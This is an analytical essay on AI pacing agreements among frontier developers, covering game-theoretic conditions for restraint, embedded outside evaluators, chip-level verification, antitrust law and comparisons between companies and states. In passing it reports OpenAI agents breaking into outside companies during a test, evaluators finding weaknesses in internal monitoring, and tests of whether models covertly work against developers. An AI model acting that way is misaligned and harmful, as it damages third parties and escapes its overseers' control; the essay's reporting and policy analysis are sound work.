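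δᵏ ≥ 0.5

At a discount factor of 0.8, restraint holds if rivals take three rounds to discover a breach (0.8³ = 0.51) but not if they take four (0.8⁴ = 0.41). If a round lasts three months, they have to discover it within nine months. A rival that notices only when the cheater releases a new model could easily be too late.

The threat also fails if the cheater can win the race before anyone responds. Suppose it has a chance w of gaining a permanent lead before its rival notices, after which it gets 5 in every round and no one can punish it. Restraint then requires δᵏ × (1 − w) ≥ 0.5. With δ at 0.8, the limits are:

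| Rounds until the rival notices | Highest chance of a decisive win at which restraint lasts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 2% |
| 4 | Restraint fails even at 0% |

A developer that expects AI to automate its own research soon may think its chance of a decisive win is well above 2 percent. A known finish line would be even worse for an agreement. Nobody can punish a breach in the last round, so both sides would race in it. They would then have nothing to lose by racing in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, note that AI may instead be a perpetual race among companies to stay ahead. The theory of repeated play is more encouraging about cooperation in a race of that kind.

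Punishment is harder to use well when there are more than two developers. If one of five breaks the agreement and the other four respond by racing, they also lose the benefit of their own restraint. False reports of cheating are another problem, since they would set off the same response as true ones. Axelrod's work suggests answering a breach in kind and then forgiving it, but a developer that expects forgiveness may risk a small breach.

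### Evaluators inside the companies

One way to detect violations sooner is to place outside evaluators inside the companies that train the models. Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable. They might notice a forbidden training run within days.

Anthropic has gone furthest in opening itself to outside evaluators. On October 15, it announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can object to these publicly without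 revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have weaker rights. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs permission to publish.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with four organisations. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will test whether models could covertly work against their developers, METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

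Sam Altman had promised assessors access like an employee's, but the terms fall well short of that. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months, that the company chooses which staff Apollo may speak to, and that it can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to meet other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's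 commitment.

A developer that wanted to cheat on a pacing agreement could leave the forbidden run off the list of things its assessors may examine, or start it after they had left. Any waiting period before publication also adds to the delay k.

Google and Meta have accepted outside scrutiny on a smaller scale. They joined Anthropic and OpenAI in the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). That exercise gave evaluators more access to private information and more editorial independence than earlier exercises had. The White House accord does not require companies to give outside auditors access close to an employee's.

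Even inspectors with good access can receive more material than they can check themselves. Mother Jones reports that the three researchers who investigated OpenAI's July break-in had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or overconfident. Short visits can still turn up problems. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring in three weeks. But confirming that no secret training run exists is harder than finding a weakness.

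Money is another difficulty. Karpf (2026) asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* who would pay evaluators enough to turn down a job at the company they inspect. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026 and says it takes no money from AI companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that one of METR's funders is Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The magazine also reports that Anthropic is paying $1 billion over five years to Accenture, whose AI business Faculty is another of Anthropic's evaluators. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which may help with the problem of staff moving between evaluators and AI companies.

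Karpf objects mainly to Amodei's comparison with banking, where the government requires large banks to have supervisors working inside them. He thinks voluntary evaluators would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He is right that Anthropic could end METR's access at any time, but rivals would see it happen, and under a pacing agreement they could treat removing an evaluator as a breach in itself. Evaluators would then need no power of their own, as long as the other companies were willing to act on the breach.

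### Checks on computing hardware

Evaluators depend on the company's cooperation, and a government is unlikely to let a rival's inspectors into its most secret laboratory. Checks built into AI chips might need less access. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes adding a small "guarantee processor" to each AI chip. The processor would produce trustworthy reports of what the chip had done, and could block some uses altogether. A country could then show that it had kept to a limit on training without opening its data centres to general inspection.

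Both sides would have to trust the processor. An American design might contain a backdoor, and people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of weakening an encryption standard to create one. Aarne and Petrie suggest designing the processor jointly, or using two processors, one from each bloc, and shutting the chip down if their outputs differ. They think buyers could afford this even if it raised the cost of the security features from 5 percent to 10 percent of the chip's cost.

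Inspectors would also watch the factories, track chips after they left, and take some apart. If they examined one chip in a thousand, the chance of catching at least one altered chip would be:

chance of detection = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

where n is the number of altered chips. It is about 10 percent for 100 chips, 63 percent for 1,000 and 95 percent for 3,000. Frontier training runs use many thousands of chips, so random checks would probably expose an attempt to equip a secret one. They are much less useful against someone who wants to copy a finished model out of the system, which might take only one altered chip.

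The main obstacle is time. Developers already own huge numbers of chips without such processors, and governments would have to register these chips or wait until they were obsolete. Aarne and Petrie think a basic version could come fairly quickly, but a system that rival powers trusted would take longer. Until then, inspectors could count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use to get a rough idea of how much computing a developer could do, but they could not tell what the developer had used the chips for.

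### Costly signals of good intent

Checks can show a developer what its rival is doing now, but before signing an agreement it also wants to know what the rival plans to do. Andrew Kydd, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), argues that states can reassure each other through gestures that would require an untrustworthy state to give up too much. In December 1988, for example, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, without asking for anything in return. A leader who planned to attack Western Europe would have needed those tanks.

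Cancelling an order for chips can signal that a developer really intends to slow down, because a developer that plans to race in secret would lose more by cancelling. Suppose that winning a rival's trust is worth 5 to any developer. An honest developer loses 3 by cancelling, since it has less use for the chips, while one that plans to race loses 8. Only the honest developer gains overall, so only it cancels. If the dishonest developer lost just 4, both would cancel and the rival couldn't tell them apart.

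By this standard, Anthropic's June offer to pause if others did was a weak signal. Letting METR in was a stronger one, since a developer with a secret training run has more to fear from an evaluator than an honest developer does. OpenAI's pauses were expensive, but they followed accidents, so rivals could attribute them to legal caution. OpenAI also published data on how fast its models were improving, which may be a better sign of intent, and Mowshowitz welcomed it as one. No frontier developer is known to have cancelled a large order for computing power to reassure its rivals. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is sincere but notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public, and rivals can draw the same conclusion.

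### Sharing safety methods

Askell and colleagues list five factors that make it easier for companies to cooperate: trust, large gains from joint restraint, small losses for a company that holds back alone, small gains from cheating, and heavy losses if everyone cheats. They recommend joint safety research partly because it can increase the shared gains.

In the repeated game, this can make up for slow detection. For any payoffs, restraint lasts if:

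δᵏ ≥ (payoff from racing alone − payoff from joint restraint) / (payoff from racing alone − payoff from joint racing)

If shared safety methods raise the payoff from joint restraint from 3 to 3.5, the right side falls from 0.5 to 1.5/4, or 0.375. With a discount factor of 0.8, restraint then holds even with a delay of four rounds.

Sharing also allows a milder punishment. If one of five developers broke its word, the other four could stop sending it new methods while still keeping to the agreement themselves. This would hurt only if the methods were valuable and the fifth company could not get them elsewhere, so it works badly for research that everyone publishes. Sharing also carries the risk, seen in Stafford and colleagues' model, that developers will use the technology sooner because it is somewhat safer.

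### Inspection that reveals too much

A developer can reassure its rivals by opening itself to inspection, but what it reveals may help them overtake or attack it. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. If detecting cheating takes more access than a state can give without becoming easier to defeat, no agreement is possible, even when both sides would be better off with one.

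One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. United Nations inspectors needed wide access to find banned weapons, but the same access could expose the forces that protected Saddam Hussein, and American intelligence did use the inspections to spy on them. The United States and the Soviet Union had an easier task when they limited long-range missiles in 1972, because satellites could count missile silos and neither country had to let inspectors in.

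How easily an AI agreement can be verified without exposing developers' secrets depends on what it limits. The total computing power a developer uses for training is fairly safe to disclose, and large data centres are hard to hide. But developers also make progress by finding better training methods, which let them build a stronger model with the same chips. To check a limit on progress itself, inspectors would have to understand those methods, which are what a rival would most like to copy. A limit on computing power is therefore easier to verify, but it restricts progress less each time a developer finds a better method.

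Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful. They argue that verification has worked when a weapon was easy to tell apart from civilian technology and was not part of the ordinary economy, and they expect a superintelligence project to meet both conditions. Their argument suits a ban on a separate government project, but it is much less convincing for a limit on how fast companies develop AI, because their most dangerous models may be the next versions of products they already sell.

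Companies face the same conflict between outside scrutiny and secrecy. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets, and that the information they most want to protect is often relevant to a model's risks. Evaluators can also become targets for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to some public models and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

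Evaluators need to keep their tests secret too, because a company that knows the questions can train its model to pass. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) proposes cryptography and secure hardware to protect both sides. An evaluator could run a hidden test on a hidden model, and each side would see only the result. This could allow stricter inspection of finished models, but it would be harder to apply to a whole research programme, where evaluators don't know in advance what to look for.

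### What competition law allows

American companies face a legal problem even if they can verify compliance with an agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, without considering the companies' reasons.

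Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause looks like a limit on output. Safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

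| What the companies do | Likely treatment in American law |
|---|---|
| Each decides alone to slow down | Lawful, because there is no agreement |
| Share signs of attacks and weaknesses in models | Low risk |
| Do safety research or testing together | Usually the rule of reason |
| Set common safety standards | Usually the rule of reason; riskier if the standards shut out competitors |
| Sign separate contracts with one auditor that can order pauses | Uncertain |
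| Agree on release dates, training limits or overall pace | High risk, possibly illegal per se |

Threat data is easier to share because it doesn't have to affect what anyone sells. A company that learns how hackers attacked its rival can repair its own systems and still compete as hard as before. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of threat data was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. But release dates and spending on training are part of how companies compete, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. If OpenAI knows that Google won't release a model before June, it has less reason to hurry or to cut its prices.

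Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed the contract with a shared auditor. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses, and other developers pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. Felstead thinks separate contracts with the auditor would be easier to defend than a direct agreement, although one company's failed test would still reduce another's output. Features such as firm commitments, notification and penalties for cheating would make a pause credible, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement existed.

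The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives joint research some legal protection. It guarantees that courts will judge such research under the rule of reason, and it can reduce damages from three times the harm to the harm itself. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes this protection as only partial. The firm expects a court to treat companies that invest jointly in safety but each set their own timetables much more favorably than companies that agree to slow down together.

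### The waiver that developers wanted

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. AI companies seem to have lobbied for more than that. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together.

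Current and former officials were sceptical of an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who heads the FTC, said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". His predecessor Lina Khan argued that existing law covers dangerous products. Stanley Woodward, who oversees antitrust at the Justice Department, thought the present rules could accommodate safety work, but he offered to meet any laboratory with a specific concern. His department was reportedly considering new guidance. Jonathan Kanter, who held the antitrust post under President Biden, said companies need no exemption for legitimate safety work because the law doesn't prohibit it.

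These replies deal well with threat data and joint testing, but they don't help companies that want to agree on pace, which the officials seem reluctant to allow. Most of the antitrust experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One of them pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a cover for standards that harmed competition.

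Companies can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether the department intends to challenge a plan. The department reopened this programme in July 2026. Four weeks later it withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*), so a company can't rely on one indefinitely. A letter also doesn't stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing.

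On September 18, before there was an agreement on speed, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down when their leaders endorsed Amodei's essay on the day it appeared, and that customers will get less for their money. They accept that each company may slow down on its own (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

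The suit appears weak because none of the endorsements set a speed, and courts usually want more than parallel statements to prove an agreement. The subscribers must also show harm, which is difficult because Google kept releasing new models rapidly. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a similar failure in another case. The plaintiffs claimed that Google's contracts had held back innovation in search, but a judge dismissed the claims because the plaintiffs could not show that better search engines would otherwise have existed.

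A more detailed pacing plan would be easier to challenge in court. Legal 500 also reports that an appeals court revived a suit against Atlantic City casinos that had allegedly fed private data on prices and occupancy into the same pricing software. Plaintiffs could liken an evaluator to that software if the evaluator passed private information about training from one AI company to another. The evaluator would be safer reporting only whether each company had kept its own public promise.

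Congress could remove most of the antitrust problem by requiring developers to stop at set thresholds, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. A U.S. law would not settle the matter abroad, and the European Union's antitrust chief has argued that competition in AI mitigates risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

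### The charge that pacing is a cartel

The American Conservative argues that an agreed slowdown would work as a cartel. AI companies lose money, it says, because each must spend enormous sums to keep up with the others. If they all slow down, they can cut that spending without fear of being overtaken, while new rules keep out smaller competitors. The magazine compares the plan to the National Recovery Administration of the 1930s, which let American industries write codes limiting their own competition. It also notes that nineteenth-century railways lobbied for published rates, which made it easy to spot a cartel member secretly undercutting the rest. On this view, embedded evaluators would similarly expose an AI company that secretly broke the agreement.

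The charge of collusion has a sound theoretical basis, because the repeated game that explains restraint among AI developers also explains price-fixing. Economists have used this model for decades to work out how quickly a cartel must detect a member that cuts its prices. Anything that stabilizes a pacing agreement would also stabilize a cartel.

The best answer is that a price cartel takes money from customers and gives it to its members, while a pacing agreement is meant to protect people who may never have bought the product, such as the outside companies that OpenAI's agents broke into. Askell and colleagues explain that companies spend too little on preventing such harm because its victims are not their customers and often can't make them pay. Competition serves buyers but doesn't protect everyone else. This also partly distinguishes AI from the engineers' case, since a client who hires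 an engineer can at least ask about quality.

A speed limit at the frontier would hold back the leaders, which might even help smaller rivals catch up. Cartels normally try to prevent that. The argument fails if the limit comes with testing requirements that only large companies can afford, or if it stops a newcomer with a better method from overtaking the leaders.

None of this shows that the companies should set the limit themselves. The American Conservative quotes Amodei agreeing that regulating all American frontier developers would be the most effective method. A waiver would be easier to defend if a public body approved each agreement and if the agreement covered only the most capable models, excluded prices, and expired unless renewed. Outsiders could also track developers' spending. If developers spend less on training and no more on safety, the cartel explanation becomes more likely.

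### Two industries that policed themselves

The American nuclear power industry shows that self-regulation can work. In 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident, electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. The institute sent experienced staff to inspect and rate each plant, then presented the ratings at meetings of the companies' chief executives. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer during the 1980s, although new government rules were part of the reason.

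Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations *Hostages of Each Other*, because one more serious accident might have closed every nuclear plant in the United States. The companies mostly served separate regions, so a plant lost no customers by sharing its methods with another. The institute also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could shut a plant down. In 1987 the commission shut down Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after operators had slept on duty. The institute then criticised the owner's management so severely that senior executives left.

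The American chemical industry had less success with Responsible Care, a programme it adopted in 1988, four years after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Members promised to follow codes on pollution and safety. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than comparable companies outside the programme. At that time, the programme required no outside inspection and had expelled no one for breaking the codes, so a careless company could join to improve its reputation and change little. The industry later made outside certification compulsory.

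Like the nuclear companies, AI developers are few and suffer from each other's accidents. OpenAI's July break-in led to calls for rules on the whole industry. But they compete for the same customers, as chemical companies do, and no federal agency has standing power to shut down an unsafe training run. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the break-in and dozens of other incidents, ITPro reports, which puts some legal pressure on the company after the fact. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning would have a better chance of following the nuclear example if an expelled developer lost something, such as its insurance, its government contracts or its right to release a model.

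## How far AI companies resemble states

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models. No authority could give the United States or China an order like that. Theories about anarchy assume that states have no authority above them, that they put survival first, and that each acts as a single body that lasts for generations. Companies fit these assumptions less well, so some of the theories' conclusions may not apply to them.

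### The order to withdraw two models

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to show the government their strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing, and both OpenAI and Anthropic praised it. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with more safeguards.

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or a second model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials feared that hostile users could get around Fable's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. Anthropic objected that the software flaws in the demonstration it had seen were minor and that other companies'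 public models could find them too, but it complied. Because it couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, it suspended access for everyone.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department regularly sends chip companies private letters telling them they need a licence for particular sales to China. The department had not used such a letter against an AI model before. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software over the internet was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

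Negotiation ended the dispute within three weeks. On June 26 the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and Fable 5 returned by July 1. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would let officials test future models before release. Bove notes that the company was preparing to go public, and investors would worry about a government that could switch off its products.

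At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The administration approved a broad release on July 8.

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law. The think tank often criticizes Trump, but the facts support much of its argument, since two leading developers had to wait for permission. However, OpenAI had received only a request, and nobody knows what the government would have done if the company had refused. The rules are also unclear, because the framework for testing models that the administration finished in August was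 still secret in mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

American developers clearly have an authority above them, but these interventions did not create binding coordination among them. On June 12 the government stopped Anthropic and left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the market, although Anthropic said that GPT-5.5 could do what had alarmed officials. Acting against one company at a time may only send that company's customers to a rival. It could also give companies a new way to harm each other. Mayer Brown cites reports that the letter followed a warning to officials from another American company, which it does not name.

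### Whether anarchy at home is a choice

The government needed only one letter to stop a leading developer from selling its best models, but its failure to set a common pace for developers may not be a choice. The June order controlled who could use finished models, and export law doesn't clearly let officials limit how a company trains its next one. In a separate article on the executive order, Just Security argued that courts would quickly block a compulsory licensing scheme that no law authorized. The administration probably could not end the anarchy alone, but Congress and the president could do so together.

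By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would create a regulator for frontier AI in the Commerce Department. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Bill | Who would test models | Power over release | Power over pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary could block a model | Regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow |
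| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Every advanced model would need approval | No direct limit |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Government could block a dangerous model | No direct limit |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what advocates of pacing want. It would bind all American developers, so they would no longer have to trust one another to slow down. But most of its measures would take effect 18 months after the president signed it, which would be September 2028 if he signed it in March 2027. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model much sooner.

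Democrats won both houses in November, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Supporters of a vetoed bill would therefore need as many as 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. One Republican backs the SAFE AI Act so far.

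Other proposals leave gaps. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown and fine a company up to $20 million a day for disobeying. But it covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured tests, Broadband Breakfast reports in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The July break-in at Hugging Face, which prompted the bill, began in an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model.

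Some states have acted without waiting for Congress. Tam's *United States* lists a New York safety law that takes effect in January 2027 and an Illinois requirement for yearly independent audits starting in 2028. Neither law would limit growth the way the SAFE AI Act would.

Companies try to influence the rules that will bind them, as states do when they negotiate treaties. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is under existing law. Unlike a state, which can refuse to sign a treaty, a company has to obey a law it dislikes, so it has a strong reason to lobby before Congress votes.

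American AI companies have less legal freedom than states to agree on limits. Two governments can lawfully sign a treaty to limit their weapons. Companies can sign enforceable contracts for chips, computing power and investment, but if they agreed to limit training, a court might treat them as a cartel. The US government has so far neither set a common pace nor clearly allowed the companies to set one themselves.

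### Companies can fail without anyone dying

Waltz assumed that states seek survival first because they can achieve nothing else without it. A conquered people can lose its government, its freedom and many lives. When a company fails, its staff usually find other jobs, and its owners may already have sold at a profit. DeepMind's founders sold their laboratory to Google in 2014 and kept working on the same problems.

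Waltz noted that firms die far more often than states. Competition should therefore push companies even harder than states to copy successful rivals. An AI company that neglects speed can run out of money within a year or two, whereas a badly run state can last for centuries.

Owners of a failing company may also gamble in ways that endanger others. Suppose a developer that has fallen behind is worth $10 billion. It can rush out a model that has a 20 percent chance of making the company worth $60 billion. Otherwise, the model causes an accident that does $50 billion of damage and bankrupts the company. The gamble is worth $12 billion to the owners on average (0.2 × 60), so they take it. They ignore most of the expected damage of $40 billion (0.8 × 50), because shareholders normally don't have to pay a company's debts themselves.

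If a rival offered the owners of an AI company $15 billion for it, they would sell, and the danger the company posed would end. No one can buy out a hostile state in this way. This difference supports the advice of Armstrong and colleagues to merge competing teams, although antitrust authorities might block the sale.

Companies can also own parts of one another. Google gains when Anthropic does well, which should reduce the enmity between them, as the 2013 model defines it. By that model's formula, if shared ownership lowered enmity from 0.5 to 0.4, a leader with a lead of 0.2 could raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.5. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed requiring AI companies to have a public charter to operate and banning such stakes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The ban might weaken the largest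 companies' hold on the market, but under the model it could also make them more hostile to each other.

### People who change sides

States are not really single actors either. Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971) shows how rival officials and military routines shaped American and Soviet conduct in the Cuban missile crisis. The administration that promised to leave AI companies alone in 2026 also recalled Anthropic's models. A Commerce official told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the recall order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

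Companies are still much less stable than states. Their boards can replace a chief executive overnight, and outsiders can influence the choice. Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia on November 12, 2026, during a scandal over a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied it directly, according to Lau and colleagues. A company's promise to slow down may therefore depend on one executive who could soon leave or be replaced.

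AI companies differ from states in how easily their staff can join a rival. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and California courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. A state would be in serious trouble if its weapons designers could move to a rival every few years. Among AI companies, this movement shortens leads. It may also make cheating riskier, because a company would struggle to hide a secret training run from staff who might later work elsewhere, although confidentiality agreements limit what they can say.

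Employees can also organise across companies. More than 1,300 people at rival developers eventually signed July's "Pacing the Frontier" statement. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, members of Congress responded by proposing the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation track how far AI systems can do AI research by themselves. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War also met, at the Pugwash conferences from 1957, but they had no common legislature to ask for a law, and Soviet scientists needed their government's permission to attend.

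National borders still matter inside companies. The June order cut off Anthropic's foreign employees from models that their own employer had built.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

Alexander Wendt questioned the theory even as an account of states. In *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992), he argued that the absence of an enforcer doesn't determine which states fear each other. Two states that meet for the first time have no particular reason to expect an attack. One makes a gesture, the other interprets it and responds, and over many such exchanges they learn to treat each other as enemies or as friends. Wendt later noted that five North Korean nuclear weapons were more threatening to the United States than 500 British ones.

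Applied to AI, Wendt's argument suggests that governments could start a race through their own rhetoric. If the United States and China each need to be two-thirds sure that the other will hold back before doing so themselves, speeches that lower their confidence from 70 to 60 percent will make both race. Each can then cite the other's conduct as proof that the speeches were right. This applies only in an assurance game, where each side prefers to hold back if the other does.

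Critics have long doubted that the United States and China are in an AI race. In 2021 the defence analyst Paul Scharre argued that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race, although he worried that competition would lead armed forces to neglect safety. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh questioned the evidence that China was racing towards superintelligence and warned that American talk of a race could provoke one.

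In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) asks whether dropping safety rules would help a country win the AI race, leaving aside whether the race is real. The belief that dropping them would help, which Abiri calls the Regulation Sacrifice, rests on three assumptions: that a lead will last, that rules seriously slow innovation, and that moving faster makes a country safer.

Abiri's evidence against a lasting lead is that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in 13 months. Test scores can also converge because the tests have become too easy, and later estimates still put China six to nine months behind. But a lead that short is a small gain for giving up safety rules permanently. The same reasoning weakens Amodei's hope of using the American lead to make time for safety.

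Much of the evidence that rules do little to slow innovation comes from environmental regulation, so it is less convincing for AI. On security, Abiri argues that deregulation would make it easier for terrorists to get help with biological weapons and for developers to deploy AI that they can't control. Those dangers could hurt the country that won the race as well as the one that lost.

Talk of a race has helped companies lobby. Abiri quotes OpenAI's 2025 warning to the government about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". That year, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which did not become law. Its supporters said that the United States might otherwise lose to China. Companies' interest in claiming that there is a race is a good reason to ask for evidence, though it doesn't make the claim false.

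The June executive order shows how this kind of talk can change a rule. Trump withdrew an earlier draft on May 21, reportedly because he thought it would hold back American companies in their competition with Chinese models, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). That draft would have asked developers to share their strongest models with the government for up to 90 days before release. The version he signed 12 days later cut the period to 30 days, although Lawfare notes that officials also worried that a voluntary review would turn into licensing.

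The objection to a 90-day review was weaker than it sounds, because the delay doesn't accumulate. If a company releases a model every two months, the review makes each one three months late, but a new model still arrives every two months. If the American lead is six and a half months, the review reduces the lead in public products once, to three and a half months. The company can also keep using the model for its own research during the review. A 30-day review would shorten the lead by only one month.

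Anthropic's models were recalled ten days after Trump signed the order, despite talk of a race. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the recall as part of the "securitisation" of frontier AI, in which decisions about who may use a model move out of open politics and become matters of national security. A government that sees AI as a security matter may therefore relax its rules to keep up with a rival, or tighten its control over its own companies.

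Talk of a race also explains competition between companies less well than competition between countries. Google would have lost customers to ChatGPT even if nobody had ever used the word "race", and better relations between the United States and China would not remove that commercial pressure.

### The realist reply

Realists answer that friendly talk can't establish what a rival intends. In a 2000 reply to Wendt, Dale Copeland argued that even states that trust each other must allow for the possibility that the other is deceiving them now or will change its intentions later. By the same reasoning, an AI model that can hack into power stations is dangerous whatever its owner says about it.

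A company's good intentions today are an even less reliable guide to its future conduct than a state's, because a company can change its leaders, owners and aims within weeks. Courts and inspectors can make up for this among companies in one country, but no similar institutions exist between the United States and China.

The realists' reply doesn't prove that a race is inevitable. Britain is also free to elect a hostile government one day, yet the United States doesn't prepare for war with it. Uncertainty matters most when a mistake would be fatal and a state could not recover in time. Amodei seems to see AI this way. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that on November 30 he proposed a legal speed limit on AI that helps build its successors, but also wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". If Chinese leaders feel the same about the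 United States, their fear depends on what American models can do as well as on American speeches.

### What carries over

Models of careless racing apply to companies about as well as to states, because they assume only that competitors gain from being first and can't count on each other to be careful. The assurance game also applies about equally well to both, as does the fear of being deserted by a partner or dragged into its troubles. The pressure to copy successful rivals should be stronger among companies, because they fail more often than states do.

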